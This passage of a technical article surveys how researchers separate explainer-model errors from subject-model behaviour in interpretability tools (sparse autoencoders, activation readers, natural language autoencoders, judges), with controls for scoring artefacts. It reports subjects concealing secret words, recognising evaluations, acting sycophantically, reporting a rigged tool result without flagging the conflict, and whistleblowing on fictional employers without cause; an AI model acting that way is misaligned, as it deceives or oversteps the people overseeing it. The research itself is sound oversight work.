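# Separating the explainer's errors from the subject model's in model-assisted interpretability

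## How one model explains another, and where errors enter

Model-assisted interpretability is the use of one language model to explain another. Interpretability researchers want to know how a language model turns input text into output text. This involves too much arithmetic for any team of people to read through, so researchers give much of the reading to a second model. The second model, called the explainer, writes labels, descriptions or grades. The model it explains is called the subject model, or the subject.

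Using one model to explain another saves a great deal of labour, but it makes errors hard to trace. If an explainer reports that a subject has a hidden goal, the subject may well have one. But the explainer may have invented the goal or worked from a misleading sample of evidence, or a bug may have garbled its answer on the way to the researcher. Retraining the subject would help only if it has the goal.

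### Activations, features and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Gemma-2-9B, an open model that interpretability researchers often study, the list has 3,584 entries. These entries do not correspond neatly to individual concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than the list has entries, so the representations overlap and each entry helps represent many concepts.

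A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to undo the overlap. It converts the activation *x* into a much longer list *f*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁),  *x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

The network learns the weights *W* and offsets *b*, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of *f* is a feature. Training pushes the rebuilt activation *x̂* towards the original *x* while keeping the number of active features small. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined an SAE that turns Gemma's 3,584 numbers into 16,384 features.

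Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, but training doesn't require this. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that features nobody could interpret would satisfy the training objective equally well. After training, someone has to work out what each feature responds to and name it.

A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that researchers train on the subject model's activations to test whether those activations carry a particular piece of information, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the information is there in some form, but not that the subject uses it.

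### Three kinds of explainer

The oldest kind of explainer writes feature labels. Its modern form dates from May 2023, when *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe the neurons (individual units) of the older and much smaller GPT-2. GPT-4 wrote and scored a short explanation for each of 307,200 neurons. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, meaning that by GPT-4's estimate they accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity. The vast majority scored poorly. Within months, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 explanations more strictly and found high error rates even among the most confident ones.

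Since then, researchers have largely moved from labelling neurons to labelling SAE features, which has become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open tools for this work, put the cost of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with one explainer and $8,500 with another. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. The explainer receives snippets of text in which a feature was active and writes a label for the feature. If the feature was active on the words "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the explainer writes "mathematics". If it was active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", the explainer writes a label about typos. Another model, the scorer, then grades how well the label predicts where the feature is active.

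An activation reader works directly from the subject model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a subject playing the game Taboo, in which it has to lead the user to a secret word, "tree", without using it. The researchers copy the subject's activations into the reader and ask in plain English what the word is. The reader answers "tree", although the word appears nowhere in the subject's input. Other readers need no question. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), introduced at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), writes a free-form description of an activation, and a partner network tries to rebuild the activation from the description. By November 2026, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani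 and Mossing, 2026) had extended the method to several layers and positions at once and reduced the number of false claims.

Judges grade what the subject wrote and need no access to its internals. One example is Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. An auditor model invents a situation and plays the users and tools in it, the subject responds, and a judge scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception and sycophancy. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and has handed the tool's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs.

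### The chain from the subject to the person reading

An explanation goes through several stages before anyone acts on it, starting with the subject model. When an explanation seems strange, the first thing to check is whether it is correct, because the subject itself may have behaved strangely. In some Petri tests, subjects tried to blow the whistle on a fictional employer for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. A judge that flags such a transcript is correct, because the incoherence is in the subject's behavior.

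The distinction is harder to see with activation readers. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's explanations of those transcripts described a user whose first language was "really" Russian. Nothing in the prompt supported that, so a researcher who compared the explanation with the prompt would probably have blamed the explainer. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English and left the response in the original language. In five transcripts where the subject switched languages, each to a different one, the explanations also mentioned the right language well before the subject used it. The explanations were therefore most likely accurate reports of a false idea that the subject had picked up in training.

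When the subject was completing a couplet about a rabbit and a carrot, another explanation from the same method quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer," which was not in the context. This is confabulation, a fluent claim by the explainer that nothing in the subject supports. Checking against the prompt is a good way to catch invented quotations, but it cannot settle claims about what the subject has inferred, because those are correct only if they match the subject's internal state, which nobody can look up.

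For explainers that depend on a decomposition into features, that decomposition is the next place errors can enter. One of the experts who worked with Kim and colleagues found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. The labels described both features accurately, but the SAE had split one pattern at an arbitrary place, and rewording the labels could not fix that. Other features were active on snippets with nothing in common. The three experts attributed failures on between 7,123 and 7,613 of the 16,384 features to this kind of noise, and on only 801 to 1,430 to the explainer. These totals are rough, since each expert judged about a hundred features by hand and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest. Kim and colleagues consider them good enough to identify the main source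 of failure, but not to diagnose any individual feature.

Even a sound feature can get a bad label if the explainer is shown the wrong snippets from the chosen body of text. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the steps of the labelling procedure one at a time. On the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance in one common score, while the design of the SAE accounted for less than 7%. The ten best-scoring features on one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten best on another. A researcher who selects features by score may therefore be choosing features that scored well because of which examples were drawn.

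The explainer is itself a language model, and it may answer from its own knowledge instead of from the subject's activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the home country of a person named Alice. The explainer might find the country in the subject's activations, or it might recover only the name "Alice" from them and supply the country from memory. The two answers can be identical, but only the first conveys privileged information, which is information found in the subject's internals that its input text does not supply.

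Explainers also omit information. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained activation readers on subjects that hid a secret word, expecting each reader to become especially good at reading its own subject. Instead, the readers became worse at this. In the clearest case, a reader without this special training named the word 94% of the time, while readers trained on subjects with the same word named it 35% of the time. Probes could still find the word inside the failing readers, so the information had reached them but they did not report it. An investigator who concluded from their answers that the subject had no secret word would have been wrong about the subject because of an error in the explainer.

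Errors can also enter after the explainer, in the scorer or grader and in the ordinary software that connects the models. The software deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) used a judge model to mark a small model's answers to trivia questions, and the first results showed 190 correct, 10 retracted and none incorrect. The researchers had already read transcripts with wrong answers in them, so they looked for the cause. Their program searched each verdict for the word "CORRECT", which also appears in "INCORRECT", so it counted every incorrect answer as correct. Neither model caused the error. If the bug had miscounted only a third of the incorrect answers, the total would have looked plausible.

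Errors can also enter at the last step, when a person judges the explanation. One of the three experts in the study by Kim and colleagues read the explainers' shared phrase for a feature, "missing", before looking at the evidence. The expert searched for examples of it, found few, and rejected the explanation. The explanation was good, and the expert later noticed the pattern in paraphrases such as "citation omitted". This expert reversed three such judgments, while the two who looked at the evidence first reversed none.

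People may also trust explanations too much. Anthropic announced its NLAs to the public as a way of turning Claude's "thoughts" into text, and Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read this will treat an explanation as testimony and the absence of one as exoneration. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) cites older research in which operators accepted wrong automated recommendations without looking for contrary evidence, but acknowledges that it did not test whether readers of model-written explanations do the same.

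Even a careful reader has to interpret an explainer's output. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's explanations referred to deception, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that they did so only at the token where the subject gave its answer, and not before it. They concluded that the subject had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. A reader who considered only the word "deception", and not where it appeared, would have reached a very different conclusion.

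### Why one number cannot identify the cause

Suppose that an activation reader examines 100 runs of a subject and reports a hidden trait in 30 of them. It is tempting to conclude that the trait occurs in about 30% of runs. That follows only if the reader never errs. Let *p* be the share of runs in which the trait is present. Let sensitivity be the share of true cases that the reader reports, and specificity the share of absent cases that it correctly leaves unreported. Then, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets out for judges,

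reported rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

This is one equation with three unknowns, and very different situations satisfy it.

| Situation | Runs with the trait | Share of true cases reported | Share of absent cases falsely reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait in some runs, always caught | 30 | 100% | 0% | 30 |
| Trait in every run, mostly missed | 100 | 30% | no absent cases | 30 |
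| Trait absent, falsely reported | 0 | no true cases | 30% | 30 |
| A mixture | 20 | 70% | 20% | 30 |

More runs would not show which row of the table is correct. Even ten thousand would only estimate the 30% reported rate more precisely, and every row is consistent with that rate. Yet the rows call for different responses. If the trait is present in every run, the subject model's problem is much worse than the reported rate implies, whereas if the trait is absent, only the explainer needs fixing.

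A reader can miss a trait most of the time even when every subject has it. Karvonen and colleagues tested their reader on 20 subjects that play Taboo, each with a planted secret word, and it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Somebody who did not know about the planting could have taken 21% to mean that about a fifth of the subjects had a secret. An investigator also cannot assume that a sensitivity figure from one experiment applies to another. Bersia and Gaintseva tested the same kind of reader on a different model, with subjects that were giving hints at the time, and it found the word 93% of the time.

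Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that explanations indicated Claude recognised it was under evaluation on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but the true rate is unknown. To get such figures, the researchers took 50 tokens from each transcript, had a natural language autoencoder explain each one, and had a grader check the explanations for signs of recognition. They counted a transcript if the grader flagged at least one of the 50. If this process wrongly flagged just 0.6% of explanations, independently of one another, it would mark 26% of transcripts even if the subject never recognised a test. The researchers compared the grader with their own reading of 186 explanations and found good agreement (97%), but this check is too coarse to rule out an error rate that low.

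A more useful comparison is with ordinary conversations with Claude, where the figure was below 1%. If false reports are just as rare on coding problems, the subject recognised the test on at least a quarter of them, and possibly all. That assumption may not hold, because benchmark problems have a distinctive format and the researchers found it difficult to build a grader that could tell a reference to a test from a description of the task.

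Scores for feature labels have the same weakness, because a low score may mean either that the explainer missed the pattern or that the SAE produced a feature with no pattern to find. High scores can also be misleading. When Kim and colleagues used only score thresholds to classify features, they labeled 58% of the noisy features in their reference set as well explained.

An investigator then needs to measure one of the unknowns directly. Running the reader on subjects known to lack the trait gives its rate of false reports, and running it on subjects with a planted trait gives its sensitivity. If neither test is possible, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes how to estimate all three unknowns from repeated judgments of the same items. The method depends on several assumptions, including that the judge accepts true cases more often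 than false ones.

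## Testing whether an activation reader needs the subject's activations

An activation reader is worth using only if it reports something that a researcher could not learn from the subject's input text. The easiest way to check is to give a model the text without the activations, ask it the same question and compare its score with the reader's. The interpretation of this comparison depends on how the activations get from the subject into the reader.

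### How one model reads another's activations

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, introduced a method that requires no training. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the subject's activation for "United States" carries the name of the country's largest city. The researcher runs the subject on a sentence that mentions the United States and copies its activation at the token "States" from one layer. The explainer, which may be the same model, then runs on a separate prompt, "The largest city in x". At a chosen layer, the researcher overwrites the explainer's activation at "x" with the copied one and lets the explainer continue. If "New York City" appears in the next 20 tokens, the method has extracted the fact. In symbols, the replacement is

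*h*′(*i*′, *ℓ*′) ← *f*(*h*(*i*, *ℓ*))

where *h*(*i*, *ℓ*) is the subject's activation at token *i* and layer *ℓ*, and *h*′(*i*′, *ℓ*′) is the explainer's activation at its own token and layer. The function *f* leaves the activation unchanged if the two models are the same. Otherwise it is a learned mapping between them.

The explainer never receives the original sentence, so anything specific to that sentence has to come through the copied activation. However, Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the explainer layers that run after the replacement can add information, so "New York City" may come from the explainer's memory.

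Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, instead fine-tuned an explainer on activations paired with questions and answers, much as developers train models to answer questions about images. In a typical example, a system prompt (standing instructions from a developer) tells the subject to behave like a pirate. The researchers collect the subject's activations during a conversation and train the explainer to answer questions about the subject's behaviour, such as what tone it takes. To use the trained explainer, they insert the subject's activations for all the tokens at one layer into the explainer's first layer and add a question in plain English.

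The activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues extend this recipe. The reader's prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a row of placeholder tokens and a question. At each placeholder, the researchers add one of the subject's activations, *v*, to the reader's own activation, *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. Scaling *v* to the length of *h* gives every inserted activation the same strength relative to the reader's own activation, whichever layer it came from. The training data consist of about a million examples of three kinds: questions about system prompts, yes/no questions adapted from seven classification datasets, and a task in which the reader predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

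The prediction task needs no human labels, so it scales easily, but it also trains the reader to recover nearby text. A reader that has recovered the text can answer many questions about it by ordinary reading comprehension. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion. An answer reached this way reveals only what the subject was processing, even when the subject is planning or concealing something.

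### Asking the same question with only the text

Li and colleagues ran the text-only control on six fact-extraction tasks that earlier researchers had used to evaluate both Patchscopes and LatentQA. Each item consists of an entity, a relation and an answer, such as the United States, its currency and the dollar. The reader received the subject's activations and a question about the currency. In the control, a copy of the same model with no special training received the input text and the question, but no activations. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens.

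The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, which served as both subject and explainer. The last column shows the inversion control, in which the model receives only a reconstruction of the text.

| Task | Trained reader, from activations | Ordinary model, from the text | Ordinary model, from reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
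| Position an athlete plays | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On average, access to the activations did not improve the reader's score. For Ministral 8B, the reader scored 0.61, below the text-only model's 0.68. Patchscopes averaged only 0.38 on Llama and 0.27 on Ministral, although the scoring favoured it because the explainer gave one answer for each layer at which the researchers could insert the activation, and any correct answer counted.

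Although the averages for Llama were equal, the trained reader was significantly better on both athlete tasks and significantly worse on foods. Part of its advantage may come from the scoring, because ordinary chat models tend to give long answers and can hit the 20-token limit before answering the question, while the reader had learned in training to answer briefly.

The control shows only that a researcher who already has the text and a copy of the model can get these facts without extracting anything from the subject. It doesn't show that the answers are absent from the subject's activations. The text-only model is a copy of the subject, so it computes much the same activations when it processes the text, and presumably uses them to answer.

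### Reconstructing the text before answering

The reader never sees the text, so the text-only control does not rule out that the reader gets its answers some other way. The inversion control tests whether the activations contain enough of the text for the reader to have used it. Li and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct text from activations, using 8.8 million passages from a web-search dataset. They applied the network to the subject's activations from the fact-extraction tasks, then passed the reconstruction and the question to a model that had no access to the activations.

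Reconstructions from every token's activations at one layer were good enough to match the trained reader's average score. A single token's activation carries less information, and the best reconstructions from one led to an average score of about 0.31, below the 0.38 for Patchscopes. But the Patchscopes score depended on trying many combinations of layers. When Li and colleagues restricted Patchscopes to one layer of the subject and one layer of the explainer, its average fell to about 0.10.

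Since then, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, have used inversion as a method rather than a control. Their system reconstructs the source text from the activation at its last token, without seeing the questions, and a separate model then answers them from the reconstruction alone. On questions about short texts that Llama 3.1 8B had processed, it scored 0.62, against 0.48 for a LatentQA reader and 0.42 for an activation oracle. Some of this lead may come from optimizing for the grader, since the same model supplied the rewards during training. Still, readers that answer questions directly do not seem to extract more information from the activation than a good reconstruction would provide.

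Zhao and colleagues also tried one-sentence summaries of patient notes. The readers that answer directly invented a wrong name for the patient in 87% to 99% of cases, while the reconstruction system did so in 10%. None of the systems recovered the correct name more than 9% of the time. With a reconstruction, a researcher can see that the name is missing before anyone asks for it. However, a system trained to reproduce the input is poorly suited to finding anything the input does not contain.

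### What matching scores show

When a text-only model matches a reader, the benchmark does not require privileged information, so a high score on it is not evidence that the reader can report a subject's hidden knowledge or plans. But the match doesn't show that the reader ignores the activations. In the currency task, for example, the reader's question does not name the country, so the reader must have recovered at least the country from the activations to answer 79% of the items correctly.

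A researcher can test whether a reader uses the activations at all by repeating the question with the activations removed. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends this as a standard check, partly because of a case study on topics that Chinese models censor. The reader in that study was a fine-tuned copy of such a model, and its answers came mostly from what it had already learned about the topics.

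Zhao and colleagues ran a similar check on the patient summaries by asking the questions without any context. Guessing gave the correct sex in 70% of cases. Their final reconstruction system also scored 70%, so it did no better than guessing on this question. The readers that answer directly scored at least 99%, which guessing cannot explain. But the same readers gave made-up names for nearly all of the patients, so evidence that a reader uses the activations to answer one question does not show that it uses them to answer another.

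Another approach is to use an explainer whose knowledge differs from the subject's. Li and colleagues tried this by training Ministral to read Llama's activations, but the reader scored no higher than 0.20 on any of the six tasks. Zhao and colleagues' reconstruction system did work across model families, which suggests that the training method caused the low scores. Li and colleagues also tested readers on invented people, about whom the explainer could have no prior knowledge.

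A reader may also draw conclusions from the activations that the subject has not drawn. In a post about activation oracles, Anthropic gives the example of a subject whose activations contain several clues that a user is Irish, although the subject has not put them together. A reader could combine the clues and falsely report that the subject believes the user is Irish. It would still pass the check of removing the activations, because its answer would change without them.

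### Harder tests and better readers

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the publicly released readers for Qwen3 models on three tasks in which text inversion cannot help. They scored at or near chance on all of them. When asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the subject had written any of it, the reader gave the same few numbers whatever the problem. It could not reliably recognise reasoning in which the subject had changed its answer to suit the user but never mentioned the user. It also could not identify what was confusing the subject in a logic puzzle that lacked a key fact.

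These failures may not all be caused by the reader. A subject that has not yet worked out a sum has no answer in its activations for a reader to find. The readers did better at explaining why a subject was about to abandon a line of reasoning, but when the researchers edited the earlier reasoning, they found that the correct answers mostly repeated keywords from the nearby text. The most encouraging result was that the readers detected subtle steering, in which researchers alter a subject's activations directly, before it was visible in the subject's output. A model with only the text could not have done this.

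Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, partly blame the training questions. They argue that the activations often do not contain the answers to the LatentQA dataset's questions about details of elaborate prompts, so training on them may teach the reader to guess. In their replacement, another model splits the subject's own written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also replaced web text with the subject's own output in the prediction task, supplied activations from five adjacent layers at a time, and doubled the strength at which they inserted them.

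To measure the effect, Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a suite of eleven tests scored so that 0 is chance. The new questions alone raised the score from 0.24 to 0.31, and all four changes together raised it to 0.44. Doubling the insertion strength added little overall but improved the score for avoiding hallucinations from 79% to 85%. The researchers describe the gains in capability as marginal and the gains in ease of use as substantial, which seems fair because the improved readers give more specific answers but still hallucinate frequently.

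The AObench test most relevant to text inversion gives the reader activations from identical tokens in different contexts. For example, "Wait, that can't be right" might follow an algebra mistake in one transcript and a misread question in another. If the reader's answers differ in meaningful ways, it cannot be relying on the tokens alone. But it may still have recovered the earlier text, because activations also carry information from previous tokens. Such differences therefore show that the reader uses the activations, but not that it gets information from them that the full transcript lacks.

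Other tests in the suite offer weaker protection against text inversion. One gives the reader activations from an equation and asks for the numbers in it, and another asks for a problem's subject area. A reader could do well on both by recovering the text from the activations, so a higher overall score on AObench does not necessarily mean that the reader has found more privileged information.

Bauer and colleagues also found that some poor results came from the scoring. Readers built on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to any yes/no question. On a test for sycophancy, the original reader's answers were correct 50% of the time, which is chance, but it gave "Yes" a higher probability relative to "No" when the subject was being sycophantic. Scored by how well these probabilities separate sycophantic from non-sycophantic cases, it reached 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *A Model Organism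 for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) takes a similar precaution by asking the reader whether the subject believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", repeating the question with the options reversed, and averaging the difference between the reader's scores for the two words.

The wording of the question can matter just as much. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) gave a reader activations from a passage in which the subject had already stated its answer, so a working reader should have been able to find it. Asked "What answer is this model going to give?", the reader was right in 2 of 16 cases. Asked "What is the model recommending?" about the same activations, it was right in 7. Both results fell short of the passing mark of about 10, which was set in advance. A negative result from a reader therefore means little unless the same wording has succeeded on a case where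 the answer is known.

The number of activations the reader gets also matters. When Bauer and colleagues asked the reader why a subject was about to change its mind, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens. With about 20 tokens it matched an ordinary copy of the subject that had the full text, and with 50 it outscored that copy.

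The comparison favours the reader, which was trained to answer such questions while the text-only model was not, so the result is weaker evidence of privileged information than it looks. A fairer baseline would give the text-only model the same training, with text in place of activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in the project, and found that the trained text-only model and the activation reader performed similarly. They mention this only in a footnote and do not regard it as strong evidence. If the result held up across tasks, activation readers would still be useful for locating information inside a model, but they would offer little advantage for monitoring a model whose transcripts are available. A proper test of this seems to be the most important experiment still to be done.

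Bauer and colleagues also suggest asking a reader the same question ten times and keeping only the items where most of its answers match. In the secret-word game Taboo, this raised the share of correct answers from 47% to 94% but discarded about four-fifths of the items. This method filters out random guesses well, but it would not remove a habitual answer, such as the numbers that the Qwen3 readers gave for every sum.

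### Choosing a question that the text cannot answer

The currency question is a bad test of an activation reader. The input names the country, and any capable explainer knows the currency, so a correct answer could come from text inversion and memory. Asking about a more obscure country would make the question harder without fixing the problem. A good test needs an answer that varies while the text stays the same and that the explainer has no other way of knowing. There should also be some reason to believe that the activations contain the answer, because otherwise a failure is not evidence about the reader. Li and colleagues suggest looking for inputs to which the subject and the explainer give different answers. If the explainer switches to the subject's answer when given the subject's activations, it has probably read something from them that was not in the text.

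A good test is whether the reader can identify the secret word a subject is concealing, provided that several subjects with different words receive the same prompt. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used three fine-tuned copies of each of four models, with one copy concealing the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". The prompts contained none of these words. The reader was a natural language autoencoder trained only on the original model. Where all three copies had identical text, the reader's explanations named the copy's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. Neither the text nor the reader's memory can explain the difference, because the text and the reader were the same for all three copies.

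The comparison with the other copies' words is essential because some words turn up whether or not a subject is hiding them. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which the reader mentioned "book" in 40% of its readings of Qwen subjects that were hiding something else. The scoring made false reports more likely, because a reading counted if any of four sampled explanations contained the word. Bersia and Gaintseva instead estimated the rate of false reports by asking for the secret word while the subject was answering unrelated questions such as "What is 15 times 27?". With either method, the rate has to be measured separately for each word, because naming "moon" in a fifth of readings would be good evidence that the subject is hiding it, but the same rate for "book" would be no evidence.

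## Testing whether a feature label earns its score

The label "mathematics" is a prediction that a feature will be active on mathematical words in any text, and researchers treat the scorer's grade for that prediction as a measure of the label's quality. A high grade can be misleading because the scorer may be able to pass the test without the label, the feature may be so simple that even an untrained subject model would have it, or the same label may score badly on the next sample. Researchers can check for each of these problems with a separate control run.

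### How a label gets its score

The oldest score is simulation, which OpenAI introduced with its neuron labels in 2023. The scorer reads the label and a passage, then guesses how active the feature is at each token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the guesses *g* and the true activations *a* over all the tokens in the test passages:

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*g* − *ḡ*) / √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² · Σ(*g* − *ḡ*)²)

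The bars stand for averages. Perfect guesses score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that simulation, which requires guessing a number for every token, would cost $4,700 per million features with a small commercial model, against about $125 for either of two simpler tests, detection and fuzzing. In detection, the scorer sees a whole snippet and answers whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some of the snippet's tokens are marked, and the scorer answers whether they fit the label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) argues that yes/no questions also suit SAE features better. A typical feature is active in fewer than one in 10,000 contexts, so predicting when it is active matters more than predicting how strongly.

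Researchers often grade the yes/no answers by balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ (share of positives accepted + share of negatives rejected)

In detection, a positive is a snippet in which the feature is active, and in fuzzing, it is a snippet with the right tokens marked. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a scorer that guesses or always answers yes gets 0.5 however many positives there are. Some studies instead report the area under the ROC curve, which takes the scorer's confidence into account and is also 0.5 at chance.

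The three scores can differ for the same label. EleutherAI describes a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explainer labels it "the word 'stop'", which is too broad, and we test the label on two snippets. In "Please don't stop now", the activation is 8 at "stop" and 0 elsewhere. In "The bus stop closed", it is 0 throughout. If each word is one token, the scores are as follows.

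| Score | The scorer's answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Guesses 10 at both uses of "stop" and 0 at the other six tokens | 60 / √(56 × 150) ≈ 0.65 |
| Detection | Accepts both snippets, the second wrongly | ½ (1 + 0) = 0.5 |
| Fuzzing, on two copies of the first snippet | Accepts the copy with "stop" marked and rejects the copy with "Please" marked | ½ (1 + 1) = 1 |

Paulo and colleagues point out that a label with a high fuzzing score and a lower detection score may identify the right tokens but not the contexts in which they matter. In practice, this label's fault would be harder to see. Most pipelines draw their negative examples at random, and few random snippets contain "stop", so the label would score high on detection too. EleutherAI acknowledges this weakness and suggests taking negatives from features that point in a similar direction in the subject model, which would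 make it harder for a roughly correct label to pass.

### Shuffled labels and rules that ignore the label

The simplest control is to give the scorer a label that belongs to another feature. If the score hardly falls, the scorer was not using the label. EleutherAI included such a random-label baseline when it introduced detection and fuzzing.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, adds a second comparison. Someone has to write software that cuts the snippets and places the marks, and the way it does so may give away the answers. Chen therefore scores a set of simple rules that use neither the label nor the words of the snippet, only facts such as how many tokens have marks and where they are. If *S* is the best score that any of these rules achieves on the same items, a score counts as evidence about the label only if

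score with the real label > *S*  and  score with a shuffled label ≤ *S*

Chen applied this to Neuronpedia, a public website that stores labels and scores for SAE features. A typical fuzzing run for GPT-2 small has twenty snippets in which the feature is active and five in which it is not. In an active snippet, the software marks only tokens with at least 0.3 times the snippet's highest activation. The number of tokens it marks in an inactive snippet is the average number of active tokens per active snippet, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens below the 0.3 threshold, so inactive snippets get more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9. In one run, every inactive snippet had two marks and every active snippet had one. Anyone who noticed this could have answered all 25 items correctly without knowing anything about the feature.

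Over 1,001 runs on 500 features, the rule "answer yes unless the snippet has *n* marks" reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969. The language models that originally scored the labels reached 0.838. The stored runs do not include the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks with the same software, which also reproduced the order of the items in every run.

The comparison favours the rule somewhat, because Chen gave it *n*, which a scorer would not know. A variant that does not use *n* answers yes if a snippet has fewer marks than the most heavily marked snippet in its run. In a preregistered test on 500 new features, this variant scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models. On a small set of runs for a Gemma model, its lead was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

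Other scores have similar problems. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 snippets around the point of highest activation, so in 91% of active snippets the peak is at the ninth of 17 tokens. Always guessing the ninth token gives an average simulation score of 0.732. In OpenAI's 2023 data, the five passages with the strongest activations come first in each file. Guessing that a neuron is active throughout those five and nowhere else scores 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 using the labels. GPT-4 did not see the order of the file, so it could not have used this shortcut. Still, a simulator can get a modest score just by telling strong passages from weak ones, without knowing which tokens matter.

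Chen's evidence on whether language models exploit such cues is more reassuring. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items so that inactive snippets had the same patterns of marks as active ones. The counting rule then did no better than chance, but the score from Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two main scorers behind the stored runs, changed by only −0.001, so Llama had evidently not been counting marks. The other main scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, accepted active snippets 24 percentage points less often when their middle token was unmarked, which suggests that it did respond to position. Those snippets may instead be harder to judge, though Llama had little extra trouble with them. Google has since retired Gemini 2.0 Flash, so Chen could not repeat the scoring with it.

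Chen also does not claim that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. A preregistered comparison of 49 features did not show that the position cue changed their order. This is only weak evidence that the cue leaves rankings unaffected, because the test also found no reordering when Chen added a position cue to half the features. The added cue raised the scores but barely changed the ranking, so we don't know whether the test would detect a real reordering.

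To remove the position cue, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text, with the peak at a random place in each. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Its average correlation was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, while always guessing the middle token scored 0.003. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same contrast at a lower level, with 0.194 and 0.019. Jev had scored higher on Neuronpedia's snippets, at 0.478, but always guessing the middle token scores about 0.72 there, so 0.331 is better evidence that Jev was using the labels. According to a further experiment, the drop from 0.478 to 0.331 came from the length of the windows and not from where the peak was, so it does not measure how much the position cue had helped.

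Even an incomplete label can easily beat a shuffled one. For example, "the word 'stop'" would easily outscore a label taken from a chemistry feature, although it leaves out the condition that makes its own feature distinctive. The control shows that the scorer uses the label and that the label is related to the feature, but not that the label is accurate.

### Labelling an untrained subject

Even an accurate label may describe something that the subject model never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by labelling the features of transformers whose weights were random, and which should therefore have no learned concepts.

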